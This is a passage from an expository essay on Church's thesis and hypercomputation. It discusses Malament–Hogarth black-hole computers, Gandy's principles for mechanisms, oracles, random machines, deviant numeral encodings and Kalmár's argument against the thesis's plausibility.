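A better reason to insist on finitely many steps is that somebody else can then check the result. When a clerk calculates a value, the last line of the working follows from earlier lines by one of the instructions. This is also true when Zeus obtains a 1, and we can count his steps and repeat them. But when Zeus obtains a 0, it follows only from infinitely many lines of working taken together, and a person who works at any fixed speed will never finish checking them.

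Turing's clerk, who leaves a note after every step, shows the same difference. For Zeus to write 0, he would need a note that reads, "The minute is up and the flag is down. Write 0." He would have had to write that note at the last sitting before the end of the minute, but there is no last sitting. More time lets the clerk apply the instructions more often, but no amount of time produces this step.

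So Zeus is not a counterexample on the human reading. But an ordinary person can look at the flag, so if something else could complete the infinitely many steps, a person might get the answer without doing anything superhuman.

### A person who outlasts eternity

In relativity theory, two clocks that part and meet again can show different elapsed times. If one twin stays on Earth while the other flies off at high speed and comes back, the traveller has aged less. A person could therefore leave a computer at home running a long calculation, go on a fast journey, and return to find that the computer has run for longer than the journey took by their own clock.

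In 1990 the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky described an observer who flies round the computer faster and faster, so that the computer's endless future takes up a finite amount of the observer's own time. But the observer's acceleration then grows without bound, which nobody could survive. There is also no moment at which the computer's entire run lies in the observer's past, so the observer can never conclude that no signal came.

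David Malament and Mark Hogarth found that some spacetimes allowed by general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, do contain such a moment. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime* there is a possible path along which a clock would tick for ever, and a single event $q$ that signals from every point of the path can reach. An observer can travel to $q$ in a finite time by their own watch. To find $h(n)$:

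1. The observer sends a computer along the endless path. It acts out $M_n$, and sends a signal if and only if $M_n$ stops.
2. The observer travels to $q$ and watches for the signal.
3. If a signal has come by then, the observer writes 1. If none has, the observer writes 0.

This computer works at an ordinary speed. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) distinguishes it from an accelerating machine because the gain comes from the structure of spacetime, not from a faster computer.

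Hogarth extended the method beyond $h$. One endless path is enough for questions such as Goldbach's conjecture, which a single counterexample would settle. If a spacetime contains a whole series of Malament–Hogarth regions, a machine in the first can test the case $n = 1$ of a harder question, a machine in the second can test $n = 2$, and so on, and they can signal the observer if one of the cases succeeds. This settles statements such as "for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2", and Hogarth showed that nesting such series inside others settles every statement of arithmetic. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) describes the result as a hierarchy of computers, each of which uses ordinary Turing machines and gains its extra power from the geometry of spacetime.

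Hogarth's simplest example is artificial, since he obtains it by removing a point from ordinary flat spacetime and stretching the region around the gap. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002), propose a more natural one, a large rotating black hole. The computer orbits outside the hole forever. The observer falls in, crosses the outer horizon, beyond which nothing can get back out, and reaches a second, inner horizon after a finite time. By then, every signal the computer sends has reached the observer. A black hole with neither rotation nor electric charge wouldn't work, because the observer would hit the singularity at its centre before the later signals arrived. In a rotating hole, the singularity is ring-shaped, and the observer can miss it.

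### What could go wrong

Etesi and Németi answer several objections. As the observer nears the inner horizon, light from the computer's whole future arrives in an ever shorter time, which compresses the light waves and raises their energy. If the computer shone a steady light for ever, the observer would receive infinite energy, but their computer sends only one short coded message, whose energy stays finite. They also cite an estimate that the gravity at the inner horizon would stretch a traveller by at most one part in $10^{55}$, for a black hole of ten million solar masses that was disturbed a million years earlier.

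The observer might also be misled by a false signal. What happens at $q$ doesn't depend only on the state of the universe at some earlier time, so light from a singularity could arrive and look like the agreed message. To guard against this, the observer can take along a copy of $M_n$. The signal's arrival time shows when the computer sent it, and so how many steps the observer has to repeat to check an answer of 1. An answer of 0 can't be checked this way because, as with the flag, the observer infers it only from the absence of a signal.

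The observer can take silence to mean 0 only if the computer never breaks down. If it breaks down after a billion years, the observer will wrongly write 0 for every machine that takes longer than that to stop. A computer that has even a tiny, constant chance of failing each year will almost certainly fail at some point if it runs forever.

The computer also needs unlimited storage. If its memory and working parts can be in only $N$ different states, then after more than $N$ steps it must have been in some state twice, and from then on it repeats itself. An ordinary clerk could therefore find out whether it ever stops by following it for $N$ steps, without the black hole. Someone would also have to keep supplying tape, because the machines that make $h$ hard to compute use more and more of it.

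The most recent work adds quantum theory, which Etesi and Németi left out. They knew that black holes evaporate, and granted that this might ruin the scheme. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects defeat every version they examine. They define the *time advantage* $\alpha$ as the time the computer has to run divided by the time $\tau$ the observer has to wait. For an observer who accelerates through empty, flat space, they find that

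$$\ln \alpha \le \pi T \tau,$$

where $T$ is the highest temperature the observer can stand, in units that leave out the constants of nature. The temperature comes in because quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat even in empty space. The limit is generous. At room temperature, one second of waiting would allow an $\alpha$ of some fifty trillion digits. But no finite advantage of a known size yields $h$, since no recursive waiting time is long enough for every machine.

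The rotating black hole has to last forever, so something has to make up for what it loses by evaporating. Borsten and Kim consider surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature. Most particles in this radiation are harmless to the orbiting computer, but over an endless time it will almost certainly meet one with enough energy to destroy it. The computer's expected life is therefore finite, roughly $e^{E/T}$, where $E$ is the energy it can withstand and $T$ is the temperature of the radiation. If $E$ is a hundred times $T$, that is about $10^{43}$ units of time.

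The observer faces a problem too. According to one proposed principle of quantum gravity, which some mathematical and numerical results support, anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up there. The observer might receive a signal for 1 in time, but can take silence to mean 0 only on reaching the inner horizon, where they would be destroyed.

These results aren't conclusive, because Borsten and Kim rely partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity and set aside observers made purely of information, who could travel as light. Still, the case for such computers was always strongest in classical relativity, and the physics that classical relativity omits seems to count against them.

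### Gandy's principles for machines

One can also approach the question from the other side and ask what any machine must be like. Gandy did this in 1980, in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms*. He thought that Turing's analysis of a clerk doesn't apply directly to machines, because a machine can change many of its parts at once. He considered devices that work in separate steps, each of which fixes the next, and laid down four principles:

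1. **Description.** A finite set, whose members may themselves be finite sets and so on, can represent each state of the device, and a fixed rule leads from each state to the next.
2. **Limited hierarchy.** There is a fixed bound on how many levels of parts within parts a state can have.
3. **Unique reassembly.** Parts of limited size, together with the way they fit together, determine the whole state.
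4. **Local causation.** What happens to each small part in one step depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size.

Gandy proved that any device satisfying all four principles goes through a recursive sequence of states, so it can compute only recursive functions. Conway's Game of Life is an example. All the squares on its grid change at once, but each square's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so a Turing machine can imitate the game by working out one square at a time. Gandy also showed that if we weaken the principles in almost any way, they admit devices that can calculate every function on the natural numbers.

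He based local causation on two physical assumptions, that no effect travels faster than light and that a device's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size. A machine that moves its head across equal squares at ever greater speed violates the first assumption, and one that avoids this by building ever smaller copies of its parts violates the second.

Zeus also breaks the principle of description. Gandy's theorem covers the first state, the second, the third and so on, and all of these are recursive for Zeus too. The theorem doesn't cover the flag's state at the end of the minute, because no state comes immediately before that one.

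The black-hole computer is harder to classify. By itself, it is an ordinary machine that can satisfy all four principles, and its signals travel no faster than light. But the combined system of computer and observer breaks the principle of description. The computer's whole endless series of states lies in the past of the observer at $q$, so the two don't go through a single series of states in which each fixes the next. The combined system arguably breaks local causation too, because a result of 0 depends on everything the computer ever did.

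Gandy's theorem shows that any machine that computes $h$ must violate at least one of the principles. General relativity alone doesn't guarantee that all of them hold, so the theorem doesn't show that such a system is impossible.

### The physical thesis and its defenders

The clerk could do everything the traveller does, which is to start a computer, make a journey, watch for a signal and write down one digit, all in finitely many steps and without insight. But an effective method allows no equipment except pencil and paper, and the traveller uses a computer and a black hole. If the scheme worked, it would therefore refute the physical thesis but not Church's thesis on the human reading.

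Even the physical thesis might survive, depending on its wording. Boker and Dershowitz state it for a person who uses any physical device with "finite but unlimited resources", and they count time among the resources. The calculation takes a finite time by the traveller's watch, but it never ends by the computer's clock, and the tape may grow without limit. A defender of the thesis could say that the scheme is not a counterexample because it uses infinite resources.

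To those who work on such machines, answers of this kind miss the point. Müller, who defends the thesis for machines as well as people, thinks that Turing cared whether a process is mechanical, not who carries it out. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that a "rule of thumb" process and a machine process are the same thing. Etesi and Németi doubt that one can keep physics out of even pencil-and-paper calculation. They imagine a group of mathematicians doing the work while one of them takes a flight, and ask why, if we allow that, we shouldn't also allow a trip to a black hole. We need a physical theory to tell us what the travellers will find when they compare notes.

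Hogarth argues that the limit of computation is a contingent fact about the world. The definitions by Church, Turing, Post and others agree, but they all assume that nobody can complete infinitely many steps, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. Hogarth ends the paper with a dialogue in which Frank, who studies Turing machines, complains that the new computers are unrealistic. Isabel replies that a device with unlimited material that can run forever is unrealistic too. When she asks whether he would give up his research if physicists discovered that time must end, he admits that he probably wouldn't.

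Isabel is right that both kinds of machine are idealisations, but they are idealised to different degrees. A Turing machine uses finite tape and finite time to compute any one value of a recursive function. We call the tape and time unlimited only because we can't set one bound in advance for every input. To establish that a single value of the halting function is 0, Hogarth's computer has to run for ever, and the observer has to be in a position to know that it did.

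Hogarth's proposal also depends on an unsettled question in physics. Malament–Hogarth spacetimes are never *globally hyperbolic*, which means that no complete description of the universe at one time determines everything that happens in them. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture is, roughly, that all physically reasonable spacetimes are globally hyperbolic. If he is right, these computers could not exist in any physically reasonable spacetime. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) also derives a converse, that every spacetime which is not globally hyperbolic is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime in a generalised sense.

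Logicians use Church's thesis to call some problems absolutely unsolvable. Etesi and Németi object that a problem isn't absolutely unsolvable if somebody could find the answer by flying into a black hole, and on this point they seem to be correct. Replying that the traveller has broken the rules for calculating doesn't answer the objection, because the human reading of the thesis supports only the claim that nobody can work out $h$ by rote with pencil and paper. Anyone who wants to say that people can't find its values by *any* means also needs the physical thesis, and has to defend it with physics.

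## A calculator who is supplied with the answers

The traveller at the black hole only writes down an answer that something else has worked out. With any other reliable source of answers, which might need no exotic physics, an ordinary clerk could also give every value of the halting function $h$. The answers might come from an oracle, a quantity in nature that happens to encode them, a lucky coin, or numerals chosen so that each question contains its own answer.

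### Turing's oracle

In his doctoral thesis, which he wrote at Princeton under Church and published in 1939, Turing imagined "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems". He called it an oracle, and the only thing he said about its nature was that it "cannot be a machine". An *oracle machine* is a Turing machine with one extra kind of step: it can write down a question, enter a special state, and continue according to the oracle's answer. With an oracle for $h$, the method for finding $h(n)$ is very short:

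1. Write $n$ and ask the oracle.
2. Copy down the answer and stop.

Oracles are more interesting when the values of one function let us work out another. Suppose we want to know whether some formula of first-order logic is provable. We can build a machine that ignores its input, goes through all proofs in order, and stops if it finds one that ends in our formula. This machine has some number $k$ on the list, so we ask the oracle for $h(k)$. Provability is therefore *computable relative to* $h$, which means that a machine supplied with values of $h$ can work it out. It doesn't follow that anyone can calculate either function, since every function is computable relative to itself, including functions that no finite text describes.

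Turing's own oracle answered harder questions, about whether something happens for infinitely many numbers, as in the twin prime conjecture. He wanted an example of a problem that even this oracle couldn't solve, and he used a diagonal argument to find one. The same argument applies to machines with an oracle for $h$. They can determine which ordinary machines stop, but not which machines *with that oracle* stop.

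The oracle can't be a Turing machine. If it were, we could insert its table into the main machine's table where the main machine consults the oracle, and the result would be a Turing machine that computes $h$, which no Turing machine can do. The oracle can't be a second clerk who works by rule either, because the two clerks would together be following one finite list of instructions. So anyone who says that people can calculate $h$ with an oracle's help still has to explain how the oracle gets the answers.

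A clerk who consults an oracle breaks the condition that allows no equipment except pencil and paper. The method meets the other conditions, since it is finite and exact, ends quickly and takes no insight. A pupil who multiplies 47 by 36 also looks up an answer, recalling 6 × 7 from memory instead of working it out. But the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 has only 81 entries, so the instructions could list them, whereas an oracle for $h$ stands in for infinitely many. We would have to exclude oracles even if nobody had thought of $h$, because we can imagine an oracle for any function, so allowing them would make every function calculable.

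*The Debate about Church's Thesis and its Converse* (2010) finds that an argument by the philosopher William J. Thomas seems to make a similar assumption, that one-step algorithms can compute non-recursive functions. According to a version of Church's thesis for clerks who do get help, a Turing machine with an oracle for a function $g$ can compute whatever a person can calculate by rule from supplied values of $g$. Turing's analysis supports this version about as well as the original, because copying down a supplied answer is another simple step.

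### A table that happens to be right

Suppose a clerk finds an endless roll of squared paper with a 0 or a 1 in every square, and the $n$-th digit happens to be $h(n)$. The clerk can follow the instruction "count to the $n$-th square and copy the digit". The being with infinitely many instructions also had every value of $h$ ready, but this clerk works with paper, needs only one instruction, and reads only a finite part of the roll to find any one value.

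The paper in Turing's analysis, however, is blank except for the input and whatever the clerk has written. Counting the roll as part of the instructions makes them infinitely long, and counting it as equipment gives the clerk more than pencil and paper. Boker and Dershowitz (2008), in *The Church-Turing Thesis over Arbitrary Domains*, make the restriction explicit by allowing a calculation to begin with any finite data but no more. This limit is natural because the instructions themselves could include any finite table.

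Perhaps nature could supply the answers. Boker and Dershowitz (2005), in *A Hypercomputational Alien*, begin by asking whether some physical constant has the halting function as its value. Kripke, whom they quote in their survey, considered the ratio between the masses of the electron and the proton. As far as he had heard, physical theory did not determine whether this ratio is even rational, so its decimal expansion might be one that no Turing machine computes. In that case, a person with unlimited time and energy could keep measuring the ratio, and a physically possible machine would produce a non-computable decimal.

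The constant would be useful here only if its digits encoded $h$, as the length of a single stroke did for the being with perfect eyesight. Reading more values would again require ever finer measurement. Physicists know the mass ratio to about eleven figures, which would give only about eleven values of $h$ at one value per digit.

Several proposed models of computation use infinitely precise quantities. Fred Abramson's extended Turing machine can store a real number on a single square, and Hava Siegelmann's neural networks can have real numbers as connection strengths. Even ruler-and-compass constructions can yield non-recursive functions if they start from suitably chosen points. Boker and Dershowitz quote the logician Martin Davis's criticism that the non-computability in such models was "nothing more than that of the real numbers provided at the beginning". This seems right, since whoever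 set up the device would have had to put the answers in.

If the answers were in the digits of a constant of nature, nobody would have to put them there, but we might not know that they were there. We could measure some digits and act out the machines, but we might be unable to check the zeros, as with a person who claimed to calculate $h$. Acting out a machine that never stops wouldn't expose a false 1 either. Measurements alone can't even establish that the constant is non-computable, because infinitely many recursive functions agree with any finite list of digits.

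If a well-tested physical theory implied that the digits of a constant were the values of $h$, we would have good reason to trust them. But we would know the values by measurement, much as we know the boiling point of a liquid. The constant, like the black-hole computer, might therefore refute the physical thesis but not Church's thesis on the human reading.

The line between having the answers and calculating them is not always so clear. Suppose someone tells the clerk that exactly $k$ of the first million machines stop when started on their own numbers. The clerk can act out all the machines, one step of each in turn, until $k$ of them have stopped, and then write 0 for the rest. Since $k$ has at most twenty binary digits, twenty supplied digits are enough for the clerk to calculate a million values. The clerk still relies on being told the right $k$, and would wait forever if it were one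 too large or write a false 0 if it were one too small. A longer list of machines needs a new $k$, and no effective method finds $k$ for every list.

### Bowie's random machine

If the mass ratio encoded $h$, it would do so by chance. In 1973 the philosopher G. Lee Bowie based an objection to Church's thesis on chance. According to *The Debate about Church's Thesis and its Converse*, Bowie described a machine that selects a function at random from all the functions on the natural numbers. On most accounts, the probability that it selects a recursive function is 0. Bowie concluded that the probability that Church's thesis is true is also 0.

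A device in Boker and Dershowitz's survey illustrates where the zero comes from. When someone first asks it about $n$, it chooses 0 or 1 at random and stores the result, then gives that same answer whenever anyone asks about $n$ again. A person could do the same with a coin and a notebook. Each input always gets the same answer, so the answers form a function.

The probability that this function agrees with a given function on the first $k$ inputs is at most $1/2^k$, so the probability that it agrees everywhere is 0. The recursive functions can all be put on a single list, so the probability that the coin produces one of them is at most the sum of a list of zeros, which is 0. The coin therefore produces a non-recursive function with probability 1.

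The mathematics is correct, but Bowie's conclusion doesn't follow from it. At any moment the notebook contains only finitely many results, and some recursive function agrees with all of them. More importantly, the instructions don't fix which function the person is supposed to calculate. Two people can follow them perfectly and fill their notebooks with different answers. Boker and Dershowitz similarly note that each copy of their device would compute a different function. They add that, because the device changes over time, one may regard it as carrying out a series of separate computations instead of repeatedly computing one function.

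An effective method has to produce the desired result whenever someone carries it out without error, and here there is no desired result before the coin lands. This requirement is why a second pupil can check the first pupil's multiplication, and it was not invented to answer Bowie. Boker and Dershowitz quote the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini as saying that random processes cannot generate "the desired values of a function". *The Debate about Church's Thesis and its Converse* treats Bowie's argument as one of several that rest on an obvious misunderstanding of the word "effective". If the desired function is $h$, the coin gets the first hundred values right only about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

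### What a coin can add to a calculation

If the probability of heads is a computable number, a person who tosses coins during a calculation cannot give the right values of any particular non-recursive function with high probability. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved this in 1956.

Boker and Dershowitz describe the idea behind one version of this result, which is to try all the possible sequences of tosses. Suppose that a method with a fair coin gives the correct value $f(n)$ with probability at least ⅔ for every $n$, and that it uses at most one toss per step. A clerk without a coin can find $f(n)$ as follows:

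1. Start with $k = 1$.
2. Write out all $2^k$ sequences of $k$ tosses, and carry out the method for up to $k$ steps with each.
3. If more than half of the sequences lead to the same answer, write down that answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to $k$ and go back to step 2.

With $k = 3$, for example, there are eight sequences. If five of them lead to the answer 7, the clerk writes 7. For any $k$, at most a third of the sequences lead to wrong answers, and more than half lead to the correct answer once $k$ is large enough. So the clerk always stops with the correct value, and $f$ is recursive.

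For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the clerk has to weight each sequence by its probability, which is $p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$ for a sequence with $i$ heads. The clerk can work this out as accurately as necessary if $p$ is computable. If $p$ isn't computable, the theorem no longer applies, because the coin is then another physical quantity with the answers stored in it. Let the decimal digits of $p$ be $h(1), h(2), h(3)$ and so on. Anyone who tosses the coin often enough can estimate $p$, and so read off the values of $h$ with high probability. The $n$-th value takes something like $10^{2n}$ tosses, which is a hundred billion billion for the tenth.

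The theorem also shows why Bowie's machine is less impressive than it seems. A fair coin almost certainly produces some non-recursive function, but for any particular one, such as $h$, the probability that a Turing machine with a fair coin computes it is 0. Likewise, if a constant of nature had random digits, they would almost certainly be non-computable, but they would almost certainly not help anyone find $h$.

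### Numerals that contain the answer

Nobody needs an oracle or a coin if the question already contains the answer. Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability*, describe several ways of writing inputs or outputs that let an ordinary Turing machine solve the halting problem. One way is to rename the numbers. Put the numbers $n$ for which $M_n$ stops in order, and name them with the even numerals "0", "2", "4" and so on. Then name the rest with the odd numerals. If, for the sake of illustration, $M_1$, $M_2$, $M_5$ and $M_6$ are the only ones among the first eight that stop, the new names are:

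| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the machine stop? | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| New numeral | "1" | "0" | "2" | "3" | "5" | "4" | "6" | "7" |

A child can now "compute" the halting function by looking at the last digit. If it is even, the child writes "0", the new name for one. If it is odd, the child writes "1", the new name for zero.

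As a way of handling numerals, this method meets all four conditions on an effective method, none of which concerns what the numerals stand for. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, finds the same gap in Turing's analysis. Turing sets limits on the clerk, such as how many symbols the clerk can see and how far the clerk can move, but these limits don't favour the usual numerals over the new ones.

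Stewart Shapiro had tried to fill the gap in his 1982 paper *Acceptable Notation*. Two simple solutions don't work. If a function counts as computable whenever it is computable in *some* notation, then any yes-or-no question about numbers becomes computable once the numbers are suitably renamed. Requiring a function to be computable in *every* notation rules out even adding 1. Shapiro proved that the only functions that meet this requirement are those which, apart from finitely many inputs, either always give the same value or always return the input.

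Shapiro's informal idea was that a person should be able to write the numeral for any number they have in mind, and to tell which number a given numeral stands for. He thought this rather vague, so he replaced it with a test. As Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022) explain in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, a notation is *acceptable* if there is an effective method for getting from any number's numeral to the numeral for the next number. Decimal, binary and Roman numerals all pass.

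The new numerals are not an acceptable notation. In the table, "3" comes after "2" because $M_3$ doesn't stop; if it did, "4" would come next. If we had an effective method for finding the next numeral, we could calculate $h(n)$ from an ordinary $n$ by starting with the name for zero, applying the method $n$ times, and looking at the last digit. No Turing machine can calculate $h$, so if Turing was right about how people handle symbols, there is no such method. A clerk can translate any numeral from one acceptable notation to another by counting up from zero in both until the numeral appears. All acceptable notations therefore give the same computable functions.

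### Rescorla's charge of circularity

Rescorla accepts Church's thesis and doesn't think that strange numerals refute it. He disputes the further claim that Turing *analysed* what it is to calculate a function on the numbers. He says that to exclude the strange numerals, we have to require that the clerk can compute which number each numeral stands for. But then we have explained computing one number from another in terms of computing a number from a numeral, which is very nearly what we set out to explain. The logician Richard Montague had noticed this circularity in 1960.

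One way to avoid the circle is to choose a single notation, such as rows of strokes, and define computability in terms of it. Rescorla objects that this definition describes only people who calculate with strokes, whereas the Babylonians used base 60. Another way is to allow every notation that a clerk can translate into strokes. This admits the right notations but, according to Rescorla, for the wrong reason. We would not accept a notation just because a clerk can translate it into the numerals in our table, so strokes must have some merit that those numerals lack. Rescorla thinks the merit is that we can compute what strokes stand for.

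He also has an example against Shapiro's test, which uses several names for the same number. Let $y_0 = 0$, and let $y_1, y_2, y_3, \ldots$ be the positive numbers whose machines stop, in increasing order. Arrange numbers in rows like this:

$$\begin{array}{llll} y_0 & & & \\ y_1 & y_0+1 & & \\ y_2 & y_1+1 & y_0+2 & \\ y_3 & y_2+1 & y_1+2 & y_0+3 \end{array}$$

The numerals "0", "1", "2", ... now name the entries from left to right, row by row. To add 1, a clerk only has to go one row down and one place to the right. But the clerk has no effective method for working out which numbers "6" and the numerals that start later rows stand for, since these are the numbers whose machines stop. The notation therefore passes Shapiro's test but is useless for calculating.

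Shapiro had considered only notations with one numeral for each number, so the example doesn't contradict anything he proved. The test is also easy to repair by requiring that a clerk can always tell whether two numerals name the same number. The clerk can then count up from zero until one of the names matches. Rescorla grants that the repaired test selects the right notations, but he thinks we accept it only because it ensures that a clerk can compute what the numerals stand for.

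### Counting as the test

Shapiro and colleagues reply by considering what people use numbers for. They borrow from Kripke the idea of a *buck-stopper*, an expression that leaves no sensible room for the question "But which number is that?" For most of us, "24" is a buck-stopper but a row of twenty-four strokes isn't. The clerk never tires and has unlimited time, so the strokes, which display the number directly, are a buck-stopper for the clerk too. People also use numbers to count things, and to count they need to know which numeral comes next. A clerk who can count in some notation can find out which number any of its numerals stands for.

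Copeland and Proudfoot (2010), in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, also defend Turing against the charge. They attribute to him the thesis that a human computer can do any numerical calculation equally well with strokes. Shapiro and colleagues take this to be equivalent, given the usual idealisations, to saying that people calculate in acceptable notations.

Boker and Dershowitz reply that we should judge a computer by all the functions it computes together, not by one at a time. *A Hypercomputational Alien* introduces E.V., a visitor from another planet, whose computer takes in balls of coloured clay and pushes out others. The computer might seem to us to compute the halting function when, for E.V., it only tells odd from even. To count as more powerful than a Turing machine, it should be able to do everything a Turing machine can, *and* something else, under a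 single way of reading the clay. The child with the new numerals can say which machines stop, but fails this test by being unable to add 1.

In their 2008 paper, Boker and Dershowitz rely on a theorem that no renaming of the numerals turns the recursive functions into a larger set that contains them all. If every recursive function remains computable after the renaming, so does adding 1. A clerk can then translate between the old and new numerals by counting, so anything computable in the new ones was already recursive in the old. Some weaker models of computation don't have this property. For example, a machine with just two counters can appear weaker than another model in one notation and stronger than it in a different notation. *Nowhere to Hide*, a set of course notes, extends the idea behind counting to objects other than numbers. It requires that a stock of basic operations can build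 every object, and that a recursive function can imitate each operation on the numerals.

This avoids Rescorla's circle, because "recursive" has an exact definition. But Boker and Dershowitz answer a slightly different question, namely when one collection of functions is more powerful than another. Rescorla asks what it is for a person to calculate a single function.

The demand that people can count in their numerals seems principled, not just a way to protect the thesis. If we ignore the order of the numbers, "does $M_n$ stop?" is no different from "is $n$ even?", since each splits infinitely many objects into two infinite parts. But the numbers have an order, and seventeen is the one we reach by counting to seventeen. A child who sees the numeral "5" and can't work out that it now means four has answered a question about a numeral, not about the fourth machine. To answer the question about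 the machine, the child would first have to translate "4" into "5". Whoever made the new numerals already had to know $h$, and no finite list of rules gives the translation for every number. An infinite list of translations would break the first condition on an effective method.

Rescorla may still be right that nobody has defined numerical calculation without circularity. But this circularity, like the one Péter found, matters little if Church's thesis is a claim rather than a definition. We don't need to define an effective method to see that a person can count in decimal numerals.

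## Kalmár's calculator, who may use any correct proof

People often know that a search will fail without carrying it out. For example, we can prove that no even number above 2 is prime without checking them all. Someone trying to calculate the halting function $h$ could likewise use proofs to identify the machines that never stop, and would then need no oracle or black hole. László Kalmár, a logician at Szeged in Hungary, based an objection to Church's thesis on this idea. He presented it at the Amsterdam colloquium where Péter also spoke, and published it in 1959 as *An Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*. Szabó (2017), in *Kalmár's Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*, counts it among the few papers written against the thesis.

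Kalmár meant the word "plausibility" seriously. On the paper's first page, reproduced in *Kalmár László* (Ádám and Dömösi, 1986), he writes that he will not disprove the thesis. He thought nobody could strictly prove or disprove it, because it identifies an exact notion with one that mathematicians use without an exact definition. But people had given reasons for finding it plausible, and he thought he had a reason for finding it implausible.

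### Two searches at once

Kalmár had already given the argument in a lecture to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in May 1956, which appeared in print as Kalmár (1957), *Az ún. megoldhatatlan matematikai problémákra vonatkozó kutatások alapjául szolgáló Church-féle hipotézisről*. He starts from a recursive function $\varphi$ of two numbers and defines

$$\psi(n) = \begin{cases} \text{the smallest } y \text{ with } \varphi(n,y) = 0, & \text{if there is one} \\ 0 & \text{if there is none.} \end{cases}$$

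Kleene had shown that for some choices of $\varphi$, the function $\psi$ is not recursive. To get the halting function, let $\varphi(n,y)$ be 0 if $M_n$, started on input $n$, stops within $y$ steps, and 1 otherwise. A clerk can calculate any value of $\varphi$ by carrying out $y$ steps of $M_n$. Then $\psi(n)$ is the number of steps $M_n$ takes before it stops, or 0 if it never stops, so anyone who knows $\psi(n)$ also knows $h(n)$.

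Kalmár's method, which we can call $K$, finds $h(n)$ as follows:

1. Act out one more step of $M_n$ on input $n$. If the machine stops, write 1 and finish.
2. Spend a while trying to prove, by any correct argument, that $M_n$ never stops on input $n$. If you succeed, write 0 and finish.
3. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The altered odd-and-even machine, which never stops on odd inputs, shows how step 2 helps. Given an odd input, a person who only acts out the machine can never write 0, but a person who reads its table can prove in one line that it never stops. Kalmár stresses that any correct finite argument counts as a proof, whether or not it follows from a particular list of axioms.

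### From Church's thesis to an unprovable truth

If $K$ finishes for every $n$, it gives every value of a function that isn't recursive. Kalmár therefore asks what someone who accepts Church's thesis has to say about $K$:

1. No Turing machine computes $h$.
2. By Church's thesis, no effective method gives $h(n)$ for every $n$.
3. $K$ never gives a wrong value, because it leads to 1 only after $M_n$ has stopped, and to 0 only after a correct proof that it never will.
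4. If $K$ finished for every $n$, it would be an effective method for $h$, which contradicts line 2. So there is some number $p$ for which $K$ never finishes.
5. $M_p$ never stops on input $p$, since otherwise step 1 of $K$ would eventually lead to the answer 1.
6. No correct argument proves that $M_p$ never stops on $p$, since otherwise step 2 would eventually lead to the answer 0.
7. No correct argument proves that $M_p$ *does* stop on $p$ either, because that is false.

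So there is a question about one machine and one input that nobody can ever answer by any correct means. This conclusion is much stronger than the usual results about unsolvable problems. Each of those concerns an infinite family of questions and leaves open whether people can answer any particular one.

Kalmár said he could have accepted an unanswerable question, though it would be surprising. But the argument also implies the answer, which is that $M_p$ never stops, even though no correct reasoning can prove this. He found that too improbable and took it to count against the thesis.

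The argument seems paradoxical partly because the letter $p$ looks like the name of a known number. Line 4 uses the law of excluded middle to show that such a number exists, without identifying it. If somebody showed that 7,000 was such a number, they would also have shown that $M_{7000}$ never stops on 7,000, and $K$ would then finish for 7,000 after all. So nobody can give an example of an unanswerable question that has been answered.

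Kalmár also had a philosophical reason for rejecting the conclusion. He points out that one can choose $\varphi$ to involve only elementary arithmetic, and he thinks statements of elementary arithmetic describe the physical world. According to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, if we can lay out some balls in two equal rows, we can also divide them into two groups, neither of which can be laid out in several equal rows of more than one ball. An unprovable truth of this sort would be a law of nature that people could never recognise. Kalmár called this idea Kantian, and wrote that nobody who believes the laws of objective reality are knowable can accept it. But he gives little reason to adopt that belief to someone who doesn't already share it.

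### A challenge nobody can meet

Kalmár also presented $\psi$ as a counterexample to the thesis. He admitted that he couldn't prove his method always finishes, but Church hadn't proved his thesis either. In 1938 Church had challenged readers who doubted a related definition of his to produce a better one. Kalmár similarly challenged anyone who doubted that his method always works to name a number $n$ for which they could prove that it doesn't.

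Nobody can prove that $K$ never finishes for $n$, because they would also have to prove that $M_n$ never stops on $n$. Step 2 of $K$ looks for exactly that proof, so $K$ would finish with the answer 0.

The challenge would be just as impossible to meet if $K$ failed for a million inputs. Each failure would involve a machine that never stops, but nobody can prove that it never stops, so nobody could identify the failure. The lack of known failures is therefore no evidence that there are none.

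Salmon (2023), in *Effective Procedures*, argues that anyone who proposes a method for settling a class of questions should also argue separately that it always ends with the right answer. He proves that no effective method can tell which procedures are effective. If there were such a test, we could use it to define a procedure $Q$ that takes any yes-or-no procedure as input. If the test finds the procedure ineffective, $Q$ answers "no". Otherwise, $Q$ runs the procedure with that same procedure as input and gives the opposite answer. Every step of $Q$ would be effective, so $Q$ would be effective too, but when applied to itself it would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no".

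So Kalmár can't just point to his instructions and leave others to find a failure. The method $K$ may always finish even if nobody can show that it does, but we have no reason yet to accept $\psi$ as a counterexample.

### Following the instruction to look for a proof

The argument from implausibility has a gap at line 4, which assumes that $K$ would be an effective method if it always finished. The supposed counterexample depends on the same assumption. But a clerk must be able to follow every instruction in an effective method by rote, and nobody can follow "look for a proof by any correct means" that way.

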